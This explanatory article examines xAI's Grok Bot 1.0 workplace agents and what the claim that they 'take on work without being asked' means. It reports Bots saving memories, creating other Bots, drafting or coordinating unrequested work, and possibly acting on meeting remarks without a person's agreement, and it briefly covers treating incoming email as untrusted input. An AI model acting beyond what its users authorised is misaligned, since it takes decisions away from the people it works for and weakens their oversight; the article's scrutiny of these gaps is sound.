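# Grok Bot 1.0 and AI agents that take on work without being asked

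## What Grok Bot is and how it reached version 1.0

Grok Bot is a workplace product from xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company. Customers set up AI agents, which xAI calls Bots, and give them office jobs such as updating sales records, processing invoices or drafting emails. xAI opened a public beta to some paying subscribers in August 2026 and released version 1.0 in November. xAI's launch post, *Introducing Grok Bot 1.0* (2026), promises in its subtitle that Bots "take on work without being asked", but later makes the more modest claim that they can recognise work and offer to do it.

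An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks as well as answer questions. The model is given a goal and picks a first step, such as opening a web page or running a command. Other software carries out that step and returns the result to the model, which then picks the next one. This repeats until the job ends or the agent needs a person. In *SpaceXAI's Grok Bot Runs Workplace Tasks on Its Own Cloud Computer*, eWeek described Grok Bot as an agent that adds persistence, because Bots keep what they learned in earlier conversations. eWeek thought the important change for IT departments was how much authority people would be delegating.

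Despite the similar name, Grok Bot is a separate app from Grok, the chatbot that xAI announced in November 2023, and each has its own sign-in, according to xAI's *Frequently asked questions*. The larger difference is that a Bot has a lasting role and a computer to work on. Both can do scheduled work. The chatbot has been able to run a job at set times or when an email arrives since July 2026, according to xAI's list of news posts (2026). The FAQ also says that Grok Bot chooses a model for each task, sometimes one from another company, and does not show the user which. Grok Bot uses accounts from Cursor, a coding tool, but a customer that has restricted its staff to approved models in Cursor cannot apply that restriction to Grok Bot.

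### Bots and the computer they share

xAI's *Grok Bot* documentation defines a Bot as "a single persistent, named agent". *Designing Grok Bot for a world of persistent agents* (2026), by the company's designers, contrasts this with an ordinary chat session, which begins with setup, runs while the user watches and ends when the conversation stops. The designers wanted an agent that outlasts the session and "can carry responsibility on its own".

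A Bot is a bundle of settings and stored material. In *A deep dive into Grok Bot*, the developer Flavio Copes says each Bot has a name, a job, its own conversation and memory, access to apps, and rules about which actions need a person's approval. A Bot can also have skills, which are saved instructions for doing a task, and routines, which run a workflow on a schedule or after an event. Its memory holds the user's stable preferences, the context of its role and summaries of past work. Bots don't share these memories, except for a few facts such as the user's name and time zone, but files and messages can carry other information between them.

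A Bot works on a cloud computer, a machine in a data centre with a browser, a file store and a command line, so closing a laptop or phone does not stop it halfway through a job. It needs permission to run commands on the user's desktop, and by default it asks every time.

A new Bot has no access to anyone's accounts. The user can connect it to an app such as Gmail or Salesforce through a plugin, which gives it a set of defined operations in that app. The user can also sign it in to a website through the cloud browser. The Bot can use a stored password without seeing it. If a site requires a human step, such as a CAPTCHA or a passkey, the user takes control of the cloud computer, completes the step and hands control back. The browser then keeps the session, so the Bot can start its next job already signed in.

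xAI's marketing is misleading on one point here. "Every Bot has its own computer" is a heading on the product page, *Meet Grok Bot*, and the company used similar words in its enterprise announcement. The documentation gives the real arrangement: one computer per user, which all of that user's Bots share. Each Bot gets its own screen, so several can work at once, but underneath they use the same files, browser sessions and logins. Cursor's *Introducing Grok Bot*, a notice from the week of the beta, told users to treat any login or file on the machine as available to every Bot they own, and xAI's FAQ warns against using separate Bots as a security boundary. Someone who signs an invoice Bot in to the accounting system has in effect signed in the recruiting Bot as well. Copes names one main exception. A Team Bot is a Bot that its owner shares with colleagues, and a colleague's chat with one usually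 runs on that colleague's own cloud computer.

The shared machine makes handoffs easy, since one Bot can write a file and another can pick it up immediately. It also makes it easy to build a system too large for its user to follow. *Grok Bot大升级，AI同事开始抢活干* (roughly "Grok Bot's big upgrade: AI colleagues start grabbing work"), a 2026 article on the Chinese technology site TMTPost, describes a Reddit user, not a programmer, who set up 21 Bots as a mock company with a general manager, researchers, editors and an auditor. He thought the work was decent, but he spent about $180 on top of his subscription in a single day. Although one Bot was assigned to manage costs, he could not work out what each of the others had used. He suspected that much of the money went on Bots messaging one another and rereading the company rules he had written for them.

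### The company's names and the part played by Cursor

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, announced its acquisition of xAI on 2 February 2026, and xAI's name has varied since. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a July report on the Grok 4.5 model, used the name SpaceXAI, as did the company's own posts in August and early September. Its posts from late September onwards use SpaceXSI. All three names refer to the same business, whose web address is still x.ai.

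Cursor, which makes AI tools for programmers, began as a separate startup. Sources differ on when it joined xAI. Axios described the purchase as done by 8 July, and the developer Michael Tsai's *Grok Bot* (2026) links to his mid-June post, which has the acquisition in its title. But xAI's *How SpaceXSI is using Grok Bot to scale customer support* (2026) says Cursor became part of the company on 14 August. A deal agreed in June and completed in August would fit all these accounts.

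Grok Bot depends heavily on Cursor. Users sign in with a Cursor account, and Cursor's privacy settings govern their data. The Bots' computers run in Cursor's cloud. Deleting a Grok Bot account means deleting the Cursor account too. Administrators mostly use Cursor's dashboard to turn the product on for a company or limit what it can do there.

It is less clear who first built Grok Bot. xAI describes an internal prototype that spread through the company. Tsai quotes a post by Kun Chen, who was "80% sure" that Cursor's product team made it and that xAI rebranded it after the acquisition. He also quotes John Bai, who writes as one of its creators and remembers an experiment with an "ambient computer assistant" that had an expressive face. Bai does not name the team, so his account does not confirm Chen's guess.

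### From the beta to version 1.0

The beta opened on 11 August 2026 to subscribers on three of the more expensive Grok and Cursor plans. It already had much of the product, including the shared computer, Bots that worked in parallel and messaged each other, and a way to teach a Bot a workflow by demonstrating it once. In *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026), xAI also promised that Bots would become more proactive over time, "picking up work before you need to ask". The company presented reduced checking as a benefit too. One employee in sales praised a Bot for running his workflow "without me verifying and reviewing", and another, in operations, recalled checking on a Bot every 15 minutes at first and then leaving it to work.

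xAI widened access twice in late August. On 3 September it released an enterprise version, adding controls over access and networks and a record of activity for audits. In *Grok Bot for Enterprise* (2026) it claimed thousands of customer organisations and noted that the heaviest use was outside engineering. That matters for who is doing the supervising, since most of these people are not programmers used to reading logs.

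Team Bots followed in late September, letting several people give work to the same Bot, either privately or in a channel of the workplace chat service Slack. xAI dated its announcement, *Team Bots* (2026), 28 September, while TMTPost puts the launch on the 26th. TMTPost also reports that on 2 October the primary Bot, which acts as a user's main contact and coordinates the others, became able to spot possible tasks and offer to take them on.

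Over the same weeks, xAI expanded what Bots could do, which gave them more ways to act on the work they suggested. Copes dates read-only access to bank and investment accounts to 26 September. In October, xAI added an email address for a user's Bots, let Bots make purchases through payment services, and let users hand over a post on X by tagging @bot. On 4 November, xAI announced phone calls, which a Bot places after the user presses a button.

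Grok Bot 1.0 most likely came out on 11 November, US time, although xAI dated the launch post 2 November. TMTPost reported on 12 November, Beijing time, that 1.0 had come out in the early hours of that day, when it was still 11 November in the United States. According to Copes, xAI's public changelog listed 0.78.5 as the latest version on 4 November, and a copy of xAI's list of posts stored on 3 November has no entry for 1.0. xAI's post dates are also inconsistent. *Grok Bot is now included with more plans* (2026) is dated 21 August in one copy and 26 August in a later list. The 2 November date may be left over from a draft, though this is speculation.

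xAI announced three improvements, and much of what they describe had reached users during the beta.

| Improvement announced for 1.0 | Already in the beta | Added or improved with 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| "Multiplayer teammates": Bots that a whole team can use | Team Bots, including work in Slack, from late September | Microsoft Teams, video calls, shared app logins, and a review step before a Team Bot's new knowledge reaches everyone |
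| "Proactive teammates": Bots that notice work and offer to do it | Offers from the primary Bot, from 2 October | TMTPost names no separate addition |
| "More capable teammates": faster and more reliable work | Browser use from August; Pages, which are reports and dashboards built by a Bot, from 22 October | Better browser use, documents and presentations, with lower use of resources |

The feature in the subtitle was thus nearly six weeks old at launch. The meeting feature is more clearly new. A Bot can join a call on Google Meet, Zoom or Microsoft Teams, answer questions in the text chat and write a summary with action items afterwards, but Copes notes that it cannot yet speak. Grok Bot comes with paid plans from $30 a month, though Team Bots need a team or enterprise plan. Big Hat Group's *xAI Weekly* (2026), from 29 November, already covers version 1.3.0, which includes handoffs between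 agents in Slack.

xAI gave no numbers for the third improvement. TMTPost pointed out on 12 November that the company had published no overall task success rate, and no measurements of the gains in speed or efficiency either. In late November the product page still had none. What xAI does publish are results from its own offices. Its support operation took on 175% more tickets without hiring, by xAI's account, and resolved some for as little as 20 to 30 cents. On 3 September it credited a procurement Bot with finding savings in the "tens of thousands of dollars", and a day later with more than $100,000.

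These are the vendor's figures about its own product, and they measure cost and volume. The support team looked more closely at the Bot's work. It started the Bot on internal notes only, with human approval for every change to a record, and later added evaluations to every run. A customer deciding how much work to hand over would want similar data on how often a Bot finishes a job correctly and how often the work it offers to do is worth doing.

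## What "without being asked" means: noticing, offering and acting

xAI's 1.0 launch post words its claim in two ways, which leave people with different amounts of control. If Bots take on work without offering first, a person may not hear of a task until it is half done, whereas if they "offer to take it on", the person can decline before the Bot starts. The company's other statements about the feature don't make clear which it means, partly because "taking on work" can mean several things.

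### Four steps from noticing to acting

Suppose a customer emails a salesperson to ask for a price and gets no answer for a week. A Bot that can read the inbox might take up to four steps.

*Noticing* means working out from the available material that something needs doing, in this case that the customer is still waiting. This changes nothing for anyone else. *Offering* means telling a person about the task and proposing to do it, before starting. The Bot might write, "Nobody has sent this customer a price. Shall I answer?" *Preparing a draft* means producing something the user can still throw away, such as an unsent reply that quotes a price. *Acting on the outside world* means changing something that other people or systems will see or rely on, such as by sending the reply, buying something, publishing, deleting a shared file or changing a sales record.

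A Bot can notice the email and write a draft without first offering to do so. Much of the confusion about "without being asked" comes from skipping the offer. A person can give approval at two points. After the offer, they decide whether the Bot should do the task, and after seeing the draft, they decide whether it should be sent. Someone who sees only the finished draft never got to decide whether the Bot should open the files, use part of the plan's allowance and add another item for them to review.

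xAI is clear about the line between drafting and acting. "Automate preparation before execution" is the first piece of advice on trustworthy routines in xAI's *Skills and routines*, a help page on repeatable work, and the company recommends requiring approval for sending, purchasing, deleting, publishing and changes to production systems. It describes every example in xAI's *Use Cases* as stopping for the user's review. It has much less to say about the line between noticing and drafting, which is where an offer would come.

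### The claims from August to November

Here is how xAI's main public statements fit on that scale.

| Statement | Steps it covers | Does a person agree before the work starts? |
|---|---|---|
| August launch post: Bots will pick up work before the user needs to ask | Noticing, then at least a draft | No offer mentioned |
| August launch post: Bots can follow up dropped threads and nudge stalled handoffs | Noticing, then anything from an offer to a sent message | Not stated |
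| September design post: a schedule, an event or another Bot can start a session | Potentially all four | For a routine, yes, when the user sets it up; for another Bot, not stated |
| 1.0 post, subtitle: Bots take on work unasked | Noticing, then at least a draft | No |
| 1.0 post, text: Bots recognise work and offer to do it | Noticing and offering | Yes, by implication |
| 1.0 post, text: Bots follow up unfinished tasks and anticipate what a team needs | Noticing, then unclear | Only where a decision needs someone's judgment |

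The statements also differ on what counts as asking. In September the designers wrote about "work that starts without a prompt", but they were mostly describing routines, where the user "defines the work once" during setup and so has asked in advance. The offers introduced in October go further, because the Bot picks a task that nobody has specified. TMTPost says that to choose these tasks, the Bot draws on the user's goals and priorities and on the information it already has about a project, including progress, deadlines and past discussions.

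The last two rows of the table come from the same bullet point in the launch post but describe different arrangements. In one sentence, Bots offer to take on work. In the next, they follow up, anticipate and "bring people in when a decision requires their judgment", with no mention of an offer. The second sentence is closer to xAI's August description of the beta, in which Bots finish jobs and "only come back when something needs your approval".

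Asking before every unrequested task is a simple rule, and users can tell whether the Bot has followed it. If the Bot instead brings people in only when judgment is needed, it has to decide when that is. If it mistakes a delicate matter for a routine one, it will carry on, and the user may have no reason to check. One product could do both, for instance by having the Bot offer to take on a task and then ask questions only at the difficult points. xAI's launch post doesn't describe such a sequence.

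### Whether the Bot waits for a yes

TMTPost reports that the user's primary Bot is mainly responsible for proposing tasks. It asks whether the user wants help and starts once the user agrees. Sensitive operations still need any approval they would normally require.

xAI's documentation only partly confirms this. According to xAI's *Create and manage Bots*, the primary Bot "checks in with you on its own". A check-in could contain an offer, but it could equally be a status report or a reminder. Neither there nor in its help pages on messaging, routines and settings does the company state that the primary Bot waits for an answer before starting a task it has found for itself. TMTPost's account is still probably right, since "offer" would be an odd word for work already under way. But a customer who needs the pause as a guarantee won't find it written down in those pages.

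TMTPost's "mainly" also allows for other Bots. According to the article, Team Bots in Slack or Microsoft Teams follow a group's discussion, work out who does what, and offer to take on tasks when the moment seems right. xAI does not allow a Team Bot to be anyone's primary Bot. So if both accounts are correct, at least two kinds of Bot can make offers, and one of them addresses a whole group.

Even a firm rule that the Bot must wait for approval would need to define what counts as approval. Users can react to a Bot's message with an emoji, but xAI's help page *Message and collaborate* warns that a reaction alone "should not carry a safety-critical decision". A thumbs-up under an offer to tidy the customer database could mean "go ahead" or merely "seen". The rule would also need to cover silence. After a user has been away for a long time, Grok Bot may ask whether to keep their routines running,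 and it can pause them if the user doesn't reply. xAI gives no matching rule for unanswered offers, though by TMTPost's account nothing should happen.

Offers also raise the question of what the user has agreed to. When people write their own requests, xAI advises them to say what the Bot may change and where it must stop. Most of the starter prompts in *Use Cases* follow that advice. The travel prompt ends with "don't book anything", the recruiting prompt with "don't contact anyone", and the invoice prompt with "don't approve or pay anything". With an offer, the Bot writes the proposal, and the user may reply with one word. If neither states the limits, they have to come from the user's standing instructions or from Auto Review, the model-based check on a Bot's actions.

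Under the heading for Bots, xAI's *Settings and notifications* lists a time zone and the controls for Auto Review, but no switch for check-ins or offers. A user who finds the offers annoying can tell the primary Bot to stop making them, since xAI intends people to change what a personal Bot does by talking to it. The user can also turn off the Bot's notifications, but this silences alerts about finished work and about questions that need an answer.

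### Work that starts without an offer

Bots do some things that nobody requested or agreed to. In the clearest documented case, a personal Bot decides which facts to save to memory, and xAI says the Bot doesn't ask first. Not every save appears in the chat. Saving facts is hardly "work" in the launch post's sense, but it affects the Bot's later work, including what it will notice.

Team Bots handle this more cautiously. In a screenshot that TMTPost describes, a Bot called Campaign has drawn two lessons from a team's edits to its headphone advertising: start with what the customer gains, then support it with facts. The Bot suggests using these lessons in future campaigns, and under the review step added with 1.0, its owner or a manager decides. The team Bot therefore only makes an offer, whereas a personal Bot acts by saving a memory before the user can object.

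According to xAI, Bots can also "suggest or create" another Bot when they judge that a job needs a long-term owner. Creating one without suggesting it first skips the offer, although the user may have asked for help with the job itself. xAI doesn't explain what determines whether a Bot suggests or creates, which matters to anyone trying to keep the number of Bots small.

It is easier to find examples of agents drafting work without first offering to do it. xAI's introductory documentation describes a Bot that watches Slack for mentions of the user's name. If a colleague asks the user for marketing copy, for example, the Bot starts writing it, then sends the user a draft to approve before replying in the thread. The colleague asked for the copy, and the user presumably set the Bot to watch, but the user has not agreed to provide the copy and might have wanted to refuse, pass the request to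 someone else or ask what the copy was for. Having a decent draft ready makes it a little harder for the user to say no to the colleague.

The designers' mock-up of the app contains similar examples. One Bot reports, "Acme's wobbling. Drafted a Thursday check-in." It has noticed trouble with a client and drafted a message, and the mock-up doesn't show it offering to do so first. Another reports that a launch post is live and has had its first 200 impressions, so the user is hearing about an action outside the app after it has happened. These messages are invented and shown without any earlier conversation, so both Bots may have had instructions. Still, the designers evidently regard it as normal for a user to learn about work after a Bot has done it.

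xAI also has rules that make sense only if Bots produce things nobody has just asked for. Email from a Bot's own address that the user didn't request in chat always waits as a draft, according to xAI, which gives email from a routine as its example. The company also has advice for when a Bot "keeps starting new work": open that Bot's chat and ask it to stop. That advice appears in a passage about Bots handing tasks to one another, so the new work may be new only to the user. From the user's side the difference is slight.

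So Bots can start work without first offering to do it, at least as far as a draft. xAI has not clearly shown a Bot that finds its own task and then sends, buys or publishes something without a person's instruction. The default settings make that less likely, because Bots draft outgoing messages for review. A user can turn off this review for a particular Bot, which then sends messages directly unless Auto Review stops it. If that Bot also follows up on things on its own initiative, it could in principle go from noticing to acting before any person knew there was a task.

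### The product-launch example

The 1.0 post includes a longer scenario, which TMTPost retells and calls hypothetical. During a product launch, a Bot notices that new customer research conflicts with the message the team is considering, and points this out in the team's discussion. Once the team settles on a direction, the Bot coordinates other Bots to revise the marketing material.

Noticing this is harder than spotting an unanswered email, because the Bot has to read both the research and the proposed message and judge that they disagree. People who know the market could reasonably differ on that. The research might cover the wrong customers, or the team might have already seen it and decided to take the risk.

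Next, the Bot raises a problem without proposing to do anything about it, so it isn't making an offer. This is probably the most attractive kind of initiative in the scenario. The team gets information it may have missed and still makes the decision, and if the Bot is wrong, someone can say so in a sentence. But colleagues see the message. If the Bot works for one person, posting in a team channel is already an action that reaches other people, possibly under that person's name. If it is a Team Bot, the people in the channel are its users, and posting there is more like checking in with them.

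Choosing a direction for the campaign doesn't settle who should rewrite the material, or when. The team's copywriter may have expected to do it, or the team may want to see one revised advertisement before anyone changes the rest. In TMTPost's retelling, nobody tells the Bot to get the material revised, and the Bot never asks whether it should. xAI may have left that exchange out to keep the story short. If the story is taken literally, though, the Bot treats a decision about the message as permission to organise the work, a problem it would have avoided by asking first.

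How much it matters that the Bot doesn't ask first depends on what "marketing material" includes. New versions of unpublished advertisements are drafts, which the team can ignore. But revising a web page that customers are already reading, or an advertisement that is already running, is an action. The Bot also gives work to several other Bots, so starting unwanted work uses more of the allowance and leaves more to check than a single Bot's draft would.

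The launch post also has a picture of a similar scene in Slack. Its description says that Research Bot asks the marketing team to work some feedback into the concepts for a headphone advertisement and copies in Copy Bot, which takes the first pass. Copy Bot didn't strictly act unasked, but the request in this scene came from another Bot, and the only reply described is thanks from someone called Kenny after the work was done. Starting a first pass at advertising copy this way is harmless, but issuing refunds this way could do harm.

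### Dropped threads and unmentioned deadlines

xAI said in the August post that Bots can "follow up on threads you dropped", and the 1.0 post has them following up on unfinished tasks. Consider the customer who never got a price. "Following up" could mean asking the salesperson whether to reply, drafting the reply, or emailing the customer. That is an offer, a draft and an outside action, all under one phrase.

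If a user requested a report on Monday and the Bot never completed it, the Bot can reasonably finish it without offering first, because the user presumably still wants it. That reasoning works badly for a conversation that the user stopped. The salesperson may have forgotten to reply, but may also have answered by phone, decided that this customer wasn't worth having, or heard from a manager that prices were about to change. The inbox would look the same in each case, so the Bot would need to find out whether the user still wants what they asked for last week.

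When a conversation has been dropped, drafting a reply may leave the decision to the user nearly as well as offering to write one. The user sees the recipient and the text, remembers why the conversation stopped, and sends or discards the message, so little harm is done if the Bot guessed wrong. Sending the reply without asking is riskier, because it might quote an old price or reopen a negotiation that the user had closed on purpose.

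In the same sentence, xAI said that Bots can "nudge a stalled handoff". This is harder to do harmlessly, because a nudge is a message to somebody. A nudge between two Bots stays inside the system, though it adds to the bill. A nudge to a colleague or client, however short, is an outside action, and the recipient will probably assume that the user is growing impatient. The default review of outgoing messages should catch a nudge sent by email or Slack. If the user has switched that review off, the Bot has to judge for itself how the recipient will take the message.

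TMTPost describes a Bot in charge of a product launch that sees the deadline approaching. It prepares the relevant material, follows up on unfinished work and reminds the people responsible about decisions they need to make. The article doesn't mention the Bot offering to do any of this first, although it says shortly afterwards that the primary Bot asks before acting. The most likely explanation is that the work is part of the Bot's job. An event organiser doesn't ask permission to print name badges, and somebody who puts a Bot in charge of a launch has arguably asked for whatever the launch needs.

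That reasoning gets weaker as the task moves away from the job. Suppose the launch Bot sees a board meeting in the calendar that nobody mentioned to it, infers that the board will want a progress report, and starts writing one. This still changes nothing outside if the Bot only prepares the report. But it may need figures that only a colleague has, and asking for them is an outside action. It may also leave the draft in a shared folder. In one of xAI's examples, a Bot writes a document from the briefs in a Google Drive folder and leaves it in Drive for the user to edit. Other people with access to the folder can read the draft too, and may not realise that nobody has checked it.

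The Bot may also have the date wrong. xAI warns that a Bot's memory is no substitute for an authoritative source, and it advises users to keep changing facts in the original system and to correct stale assumptions. A deadline is one such fact. A user who assigns the work usually gives the date, but a Bot that starts unasked may infer it from an old message or a calendar entry, and the user may not notice the error in a polished report. If the Bot first writes, "The board seems to meet on Thursday. Shall I start a progress report?", the user can reply that the meeting has moved to next month.

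## What can start a Bot working

Copes lists three ways to start a Bot: the user messages it, a routine or outside event triggers it, or another Bot calls it. Elsewhere in his guide he describes two more: the primary Bot's own check-ins and a Bot's presence in a work chat or meeting. In most of these cases a person has agreed to something, but the cases differ in who agreed, how long ago, and how much they knew about the task.

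| Trigger | Who authorised the work | When | How specifically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct message | The user | Just before it starts | As specifically as the message |
| Primary Bot's check-in | The user, by choosing a primary Bot | At setup, and again if they accept an offer | Barely, until they accept an offer |
| Scheduled routine | Whoever set up the routine | Possibly months earlier | Task and time fixed, material unknown |
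| Event routine | Whoever set it up, though someone else may cause the event | Possibly months earlier | Kind of event and response fixed, particular case unknown |
| Message from another Bot | Usually nobody directly | Whenever a person set the first Bot going | In the sending Bot's words |
| Slack or Teams conversation, or a meeting | Whoever mentions or invites the Bot | At the time, or earlier through a calendar | Anything from an exact question to a passing remark |

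### Messages from the user

The simplest way to start a Bot is to send it a direct message. According to xAI, a message from the user takes priority over background work and can redirect a Bot partway through a task. Writing "Stop now" ends the work but doesn't reverse anything the Bot has already done.

Users can also start their primary Bot from outside the app by replying to a post on X with @bot and a request. The Bot begins work straight away. Copes says it receives the reply, the post above it and anything either of them quotes. Someone other than the user may therefore have written most of what the Bot reads.

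When a voice call leaves work to do, the Bot may follow up afterwards in the chat with next steps or results, even if the user talked about the work without asking for it. Anyone who wonders why the Bot is doing the work can read the call's transcript.

### The primary Bot's check-ins

When Copes opened the app on 30 September, he saw a dialog for creating a primary Bot or promoting an existing one. According to the dialog, "Primary Bot does work proactively" and would check in when it needed his help. This choice is the only consent a user gives before the check-ins begin. It may be hard to reverse, because the primary Bot's menu has an option to replace it with another Bot instead of the delete option that other Bots have.

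Copes passes on one real example from Matt Palmer, who makes walkthrough videos of the product. Palmer's Bot found that a reservation needed updating and messaged him about it. That was a sensible suggestion, but one example doesn't show how many useless suggestions a user gets for each good one.

TMTPost says the Bot uses the user's goals, deadlines and past discussions, but xAI's help page on managing Bots has only one sentence about check-ins. It doesn't say how often they happen, or whether the Bot rereads the inbox and calendar each time or relies on what it already knows. It also doesn't explain how the Bot ranks an unanswered customer against a late report, or whether turning down an offer makes a similar one less likely.

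Check-ins are harder to supervise than routines, which have a visible instruction, a schedule and a pause switch. A user who wants more predictable help could set up a routine that lists unanswered emails every morning and does nothing else.

### Memory as a source of work

A Bot selects most of what goes into its memory, and that memory affects which tasks it identifies as necessary. If it has saved that someone is on the launch team, it may keep finding launch work for them after they move to another project.

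A personal Bot has no screen that lists its memories, so users manage them by talking to it. xAI suggests asking "What do you remember about me?", then telling the Bot what is out of date or what to forget. The answer comes from the same model that chose what to save, and users can't check it against a stored list to see whether the Bot left anything out.

All of a user's Bots share a few facts. Any Bot can correct one of these facts, but to remove it completely, the user has to ask the Bot that saved it. Resetting a conversation doesn't erase the memory.

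Users can import what another AI assistant has stored about them, and Grok Bot sends the import to the primary Bot. Copes advises reading the text first because it can easily include outdated preferences. This is good advice because the primary Bot is the only one whose job includes suggesting work.

### Routines that run on a schedule

To create a routine, a user describes it in chat and the Bot writes it. The Bot may have misunderstood, so it is worth opening the routine to check the saved instruction and the schedule, which the app shows in ordinary words. xAI also recommends confirming which Bot owns the routine, where its information comes from, what needs approval and what should happen if a source is missing.

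Scheduled times use the time zone in the user's settings, and a new routine first runs at its next scheduled time. If someone sets up a daily 8:00 a.m. job at 8:05 a.m., it first runs the following morning.

Copes had a Bot check his blog every morning and told it to report any source it couldn't open. In the report he shows, the Bot confirmed that the day's posts were live and marked his locked analytics site as unverified. The Bot did what he asked, but this is one run of a job that involves only reading and reporting.

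Some routines take much less thought to set up. When a product is sold out, the user can press "Notify me", and the Bot creates a routine to watch for it. Routines can also come from other people. A Bot template lets someone copy a Bot that another user designed, and it can include routines, so a stranger may have written the standing instructions that the Bot follows when it uses that person's accounts. Copes recommends watching a copied Bot do one safe task before turning on its routines.

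### Routines that wait for an event

An event routine starts when something happens in another system. xAI lists these sources:

- a message or reaction in Slack
- activity in GitHub, where programmers store code, or Linear, a task tracker
- an alert from Sentry, which reports software errors, or PagerDuty, which notifies staff of outages
- an email to the Bots' own address
- a webhook, which is a web address that other software can call to start the routine

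Each routine has a matching rule that determines which events start it. In Slack, a routine can respond to a mention of the Bot, a certain phrase, the user's reaction to a message, or every message. It can watch one channel or the whole workspace. An email rule can accept mail from anyone, from named senders or from one organisation. The example triggers in xAI's design post include a failed check on a proposed code change and a comment containing "/fix". Events from before the user added the trigger don't start the routine.

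xAI advises against broad rules such as "every new message", because they waste usage and make it more likely that the Bot acts on something irrelevant. They also let more people set the Bot going. If a routine accepts email from anyone, then anyone who knows the address can start it. A webhook is stricter, since the caller needs a secret key, but the caller can send text that the Bot receives together with the routine's instruction. For email at least, Copes says, Bots treat incoming messages as untrusted information and don't take instructions in them as permission to act.

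### Testing, limits and pausing

Many routines have a Test button, which runs the routine immediately. A test is a real run that can change files and use connected apps, so xAI tells users to choose safe inputs and keep approval switched on for anything that makes changes. For routines without the button, xAI suggests asking the Bot to do the job once in chat.

The documented limits on routines are generous:

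| Limit | Amount |
|---|---|
| Routines per Bot | 50 |
| Shortest gap between scheduled runs | 5 minutes |
| Runs of one routine | 200 an hour |
| Runs of all a user's routines together | 300 an hour |
| Run records kept for each routine | 20 |

A routine set to the shortest interval runs 288 times a day, and 25 such routines would reach the overall limit. Event routines can run more often than scheduled ones because only the hourly caps limit them. Runs beyond a cap fail and Grok Bot doesn't retry them, so a routine alone is not a reliable way to catch urgent messages. xAI also acknowledges a fault that can make runs fail when a user is well below the limits, because all Grok Bot customers' routines share one allowance.

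The 20 records matter more for supervision. Each one shows whether a run is in progress, has succeeded or has failed, and gives the reason for any failure. They cover almost three weeks of a daily job but only 100 minutes of a job that runs every five minutes, so if that job fails at midnight, the record is gone before anyone arrives for work. The Bot's chat may still show what happened, but Copes notes that Bots now stay quiet when a run has nothing to report. For frequent jobs, it would help to have the Bot keep a log in a file.

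A switch beside each routine pauses and resumes it. A Bot hidden from the sidebar stays active, and its routines keep running. Deleting a Bot permanently removes its routines.

If a user has been away for a long time, Grok Bot may ask about their routines and pause them if the user doesn't reply. This is a sensible default, because the person who wanted the work may have changed jobs. But xAI doesn't define "a long period away", and says only that Grok Bot "may" ask. A company that needs an employee's routines to stop when the employee leaves should turn them off itself.

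### A support message that starts a bug hunt

One of xAI's sample routines shows how an instruction can apply to messages that arrive later. Suppose an engineer wants help with faults that customers report. She tells her Bot to watch the Slack channel #customer-escalations for messages that contain both a link to a support ticket and the phrase "needs repro", meaning that someone should try to reproduce the fault.

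Three weeks later, a colleague in support posts such a message while the engineer is asleep. The routine starts, and the Bot opens the ticket and tries to reproduce the fault in staging, the company's test copy of the software. It posts its findings in its chat with the engineer, who reads them in the morning. She has told it not to reply in Slack without her approval, so the colleague hears nothing until she approves a reply.

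It would be odd to call this work unasked, even though the engineer had never seen the ticket and the colleague may not have known that the Bot existed. The engineer chose the channel, the phrase, the task, where the Bot would do it and when it would stop. She left open only which tickets would turn up. Offering to do the work first would add little, because she has already agreed to this kind of job.

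The answer changes if the instruction is vaguer. If she had told the Bot to read every message in the channel and deal with whatever needed attention, it would have had to find the tasks as well as do them. The app would still label this a routine, but it would be much closer to a check-in, except that the Bot would do the work without offering first.

Even the narrow version can start runs that nobody wants. A message saying that a ticket "no longer needs repro" could trigger one because it contains the right phrase. The instruction may also become outdated, for instance if the support team starts using the phrase for requests that another group handles. In staging, such mistakes mostly waste time and usage, but they would be much worse in a routine that issued refunds.

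### Messages from other Bots

One Bot can send another a message, which wakes the second Bot and gives it a task. The sender doesn't have to wait for the answer. This is useful when one Bot works with the sales system and another writes the reports. The user can see the handoff in the conversation. But the first Bot writes the second one's instructions, and the user's original request may have been fairly general.

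A mock-up in xAI's design post shows how two short requests can start daily conversations among four Bots. A user asks one Bot to check in with everyone, and it exchanges six messages with three other Bots before reporting that all is well. The user then asks for the same thing every morning, and the Bot creates a routine.

xAI's help page is frank about stopping Bots from messaging each other: "There is no switch for this." The user has to tell them not to, and then ask each Bot to remember the rule. That is a weak control for someone with dozens of Bots. It also sits awkwardly with xAI's own advice to back up safety limits with approvals and Auto Review rules and not to depend on memory alone.

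The missing switch fits a deliberate design choice. xAI's designers considered dashboards, assignment boards and explicit handoff controls, but decided that each would make the user do more coordination. Instead, Bots pass routine work to one another and bring in the user when a decision needs judgment. This saves effort, but a user who wants to approve each handoff can only ask the Bots to wait for approval.

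A Bot can hand off work only when it is acting for one particular person. A personal Bot can't do this in a Slack channel, because the thread is shared and the Bot is acting for nobody in particular. A Team Bot in the same channel can hand off work, but only to the Bots of the colleague who mentioned it. This ties the work to that colleague's account, though they may not have known that their question would start other Bots working.

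### Conversations and meetings

A Team Bot has its own handle in Slack, and a colleague usually starts it by mentioning it. The owner decides who has access but doesn't approve each request. Copes says that Slack posts from apps and automated workflows can also start a Bot, and that the Bot's owner pays for the replies if these posts aren't linked to a Cursor account.

TMTPost describes a looser case, in which a Team Bot follows a discussion and offers to take something on. The team has authorised the Bot to be in the channel, but nobody has authorised the task until someone accepts the offer. xAI's announcements give no rule for when a Bot should speak up, which matters in a busy channel, where people often say that something should be done without meaning right away.

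Joining a meeting takes more steps. The user pastes the link into the Bot's chat and approves a confirmation card, then the host lets the Bot in. Its name on the call shows whose Bot it is and that it is transcribing. TMTPost reports that the Bot can join scheduled meetings automatically if the user connects a calendar, so connecting it once may cover months of calls.

Letting a Bot attend a meeting doesn't give it permission to do the work people discuss there. If the Bot only posts a summary and action items, the user still decides what happens next. But TMTPost reports that Bots can also carry on with tasks based on what was said, without explaining whether somebody has to ask them to. If nobody has to, a Bot could treat a remark such as "we should update that price list" as an instruction, even if the speaker had no authority over prices. A user can stop the Bot from answering in the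 meeting's chat, but that setting concerns its replies during the call.

### What self-starting work costs

Each routine run and each Bot reply, including replies to other Bots, uses some of the plan's allowance. Users know when they have sent a direct message, but the other triggers use the allowance while nobody is watching. xAI warns that an hourly schedule, a short interval or a trigger on a busy Slack channel can use up a week's allowance in a day.

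Most of the savings come from running less often. A job that runs every 15 minutes runs 96 times a day, whether or not anything has changed. Copes relays advice to use an event trigger where one exists, and to keep schedules for noticing when something expected hasn't happened, such as a blog post that failed to appear. He also suggests giving recurring work to a fresh Bot with a narrow job, because it has less earlier conversation to read on each run.

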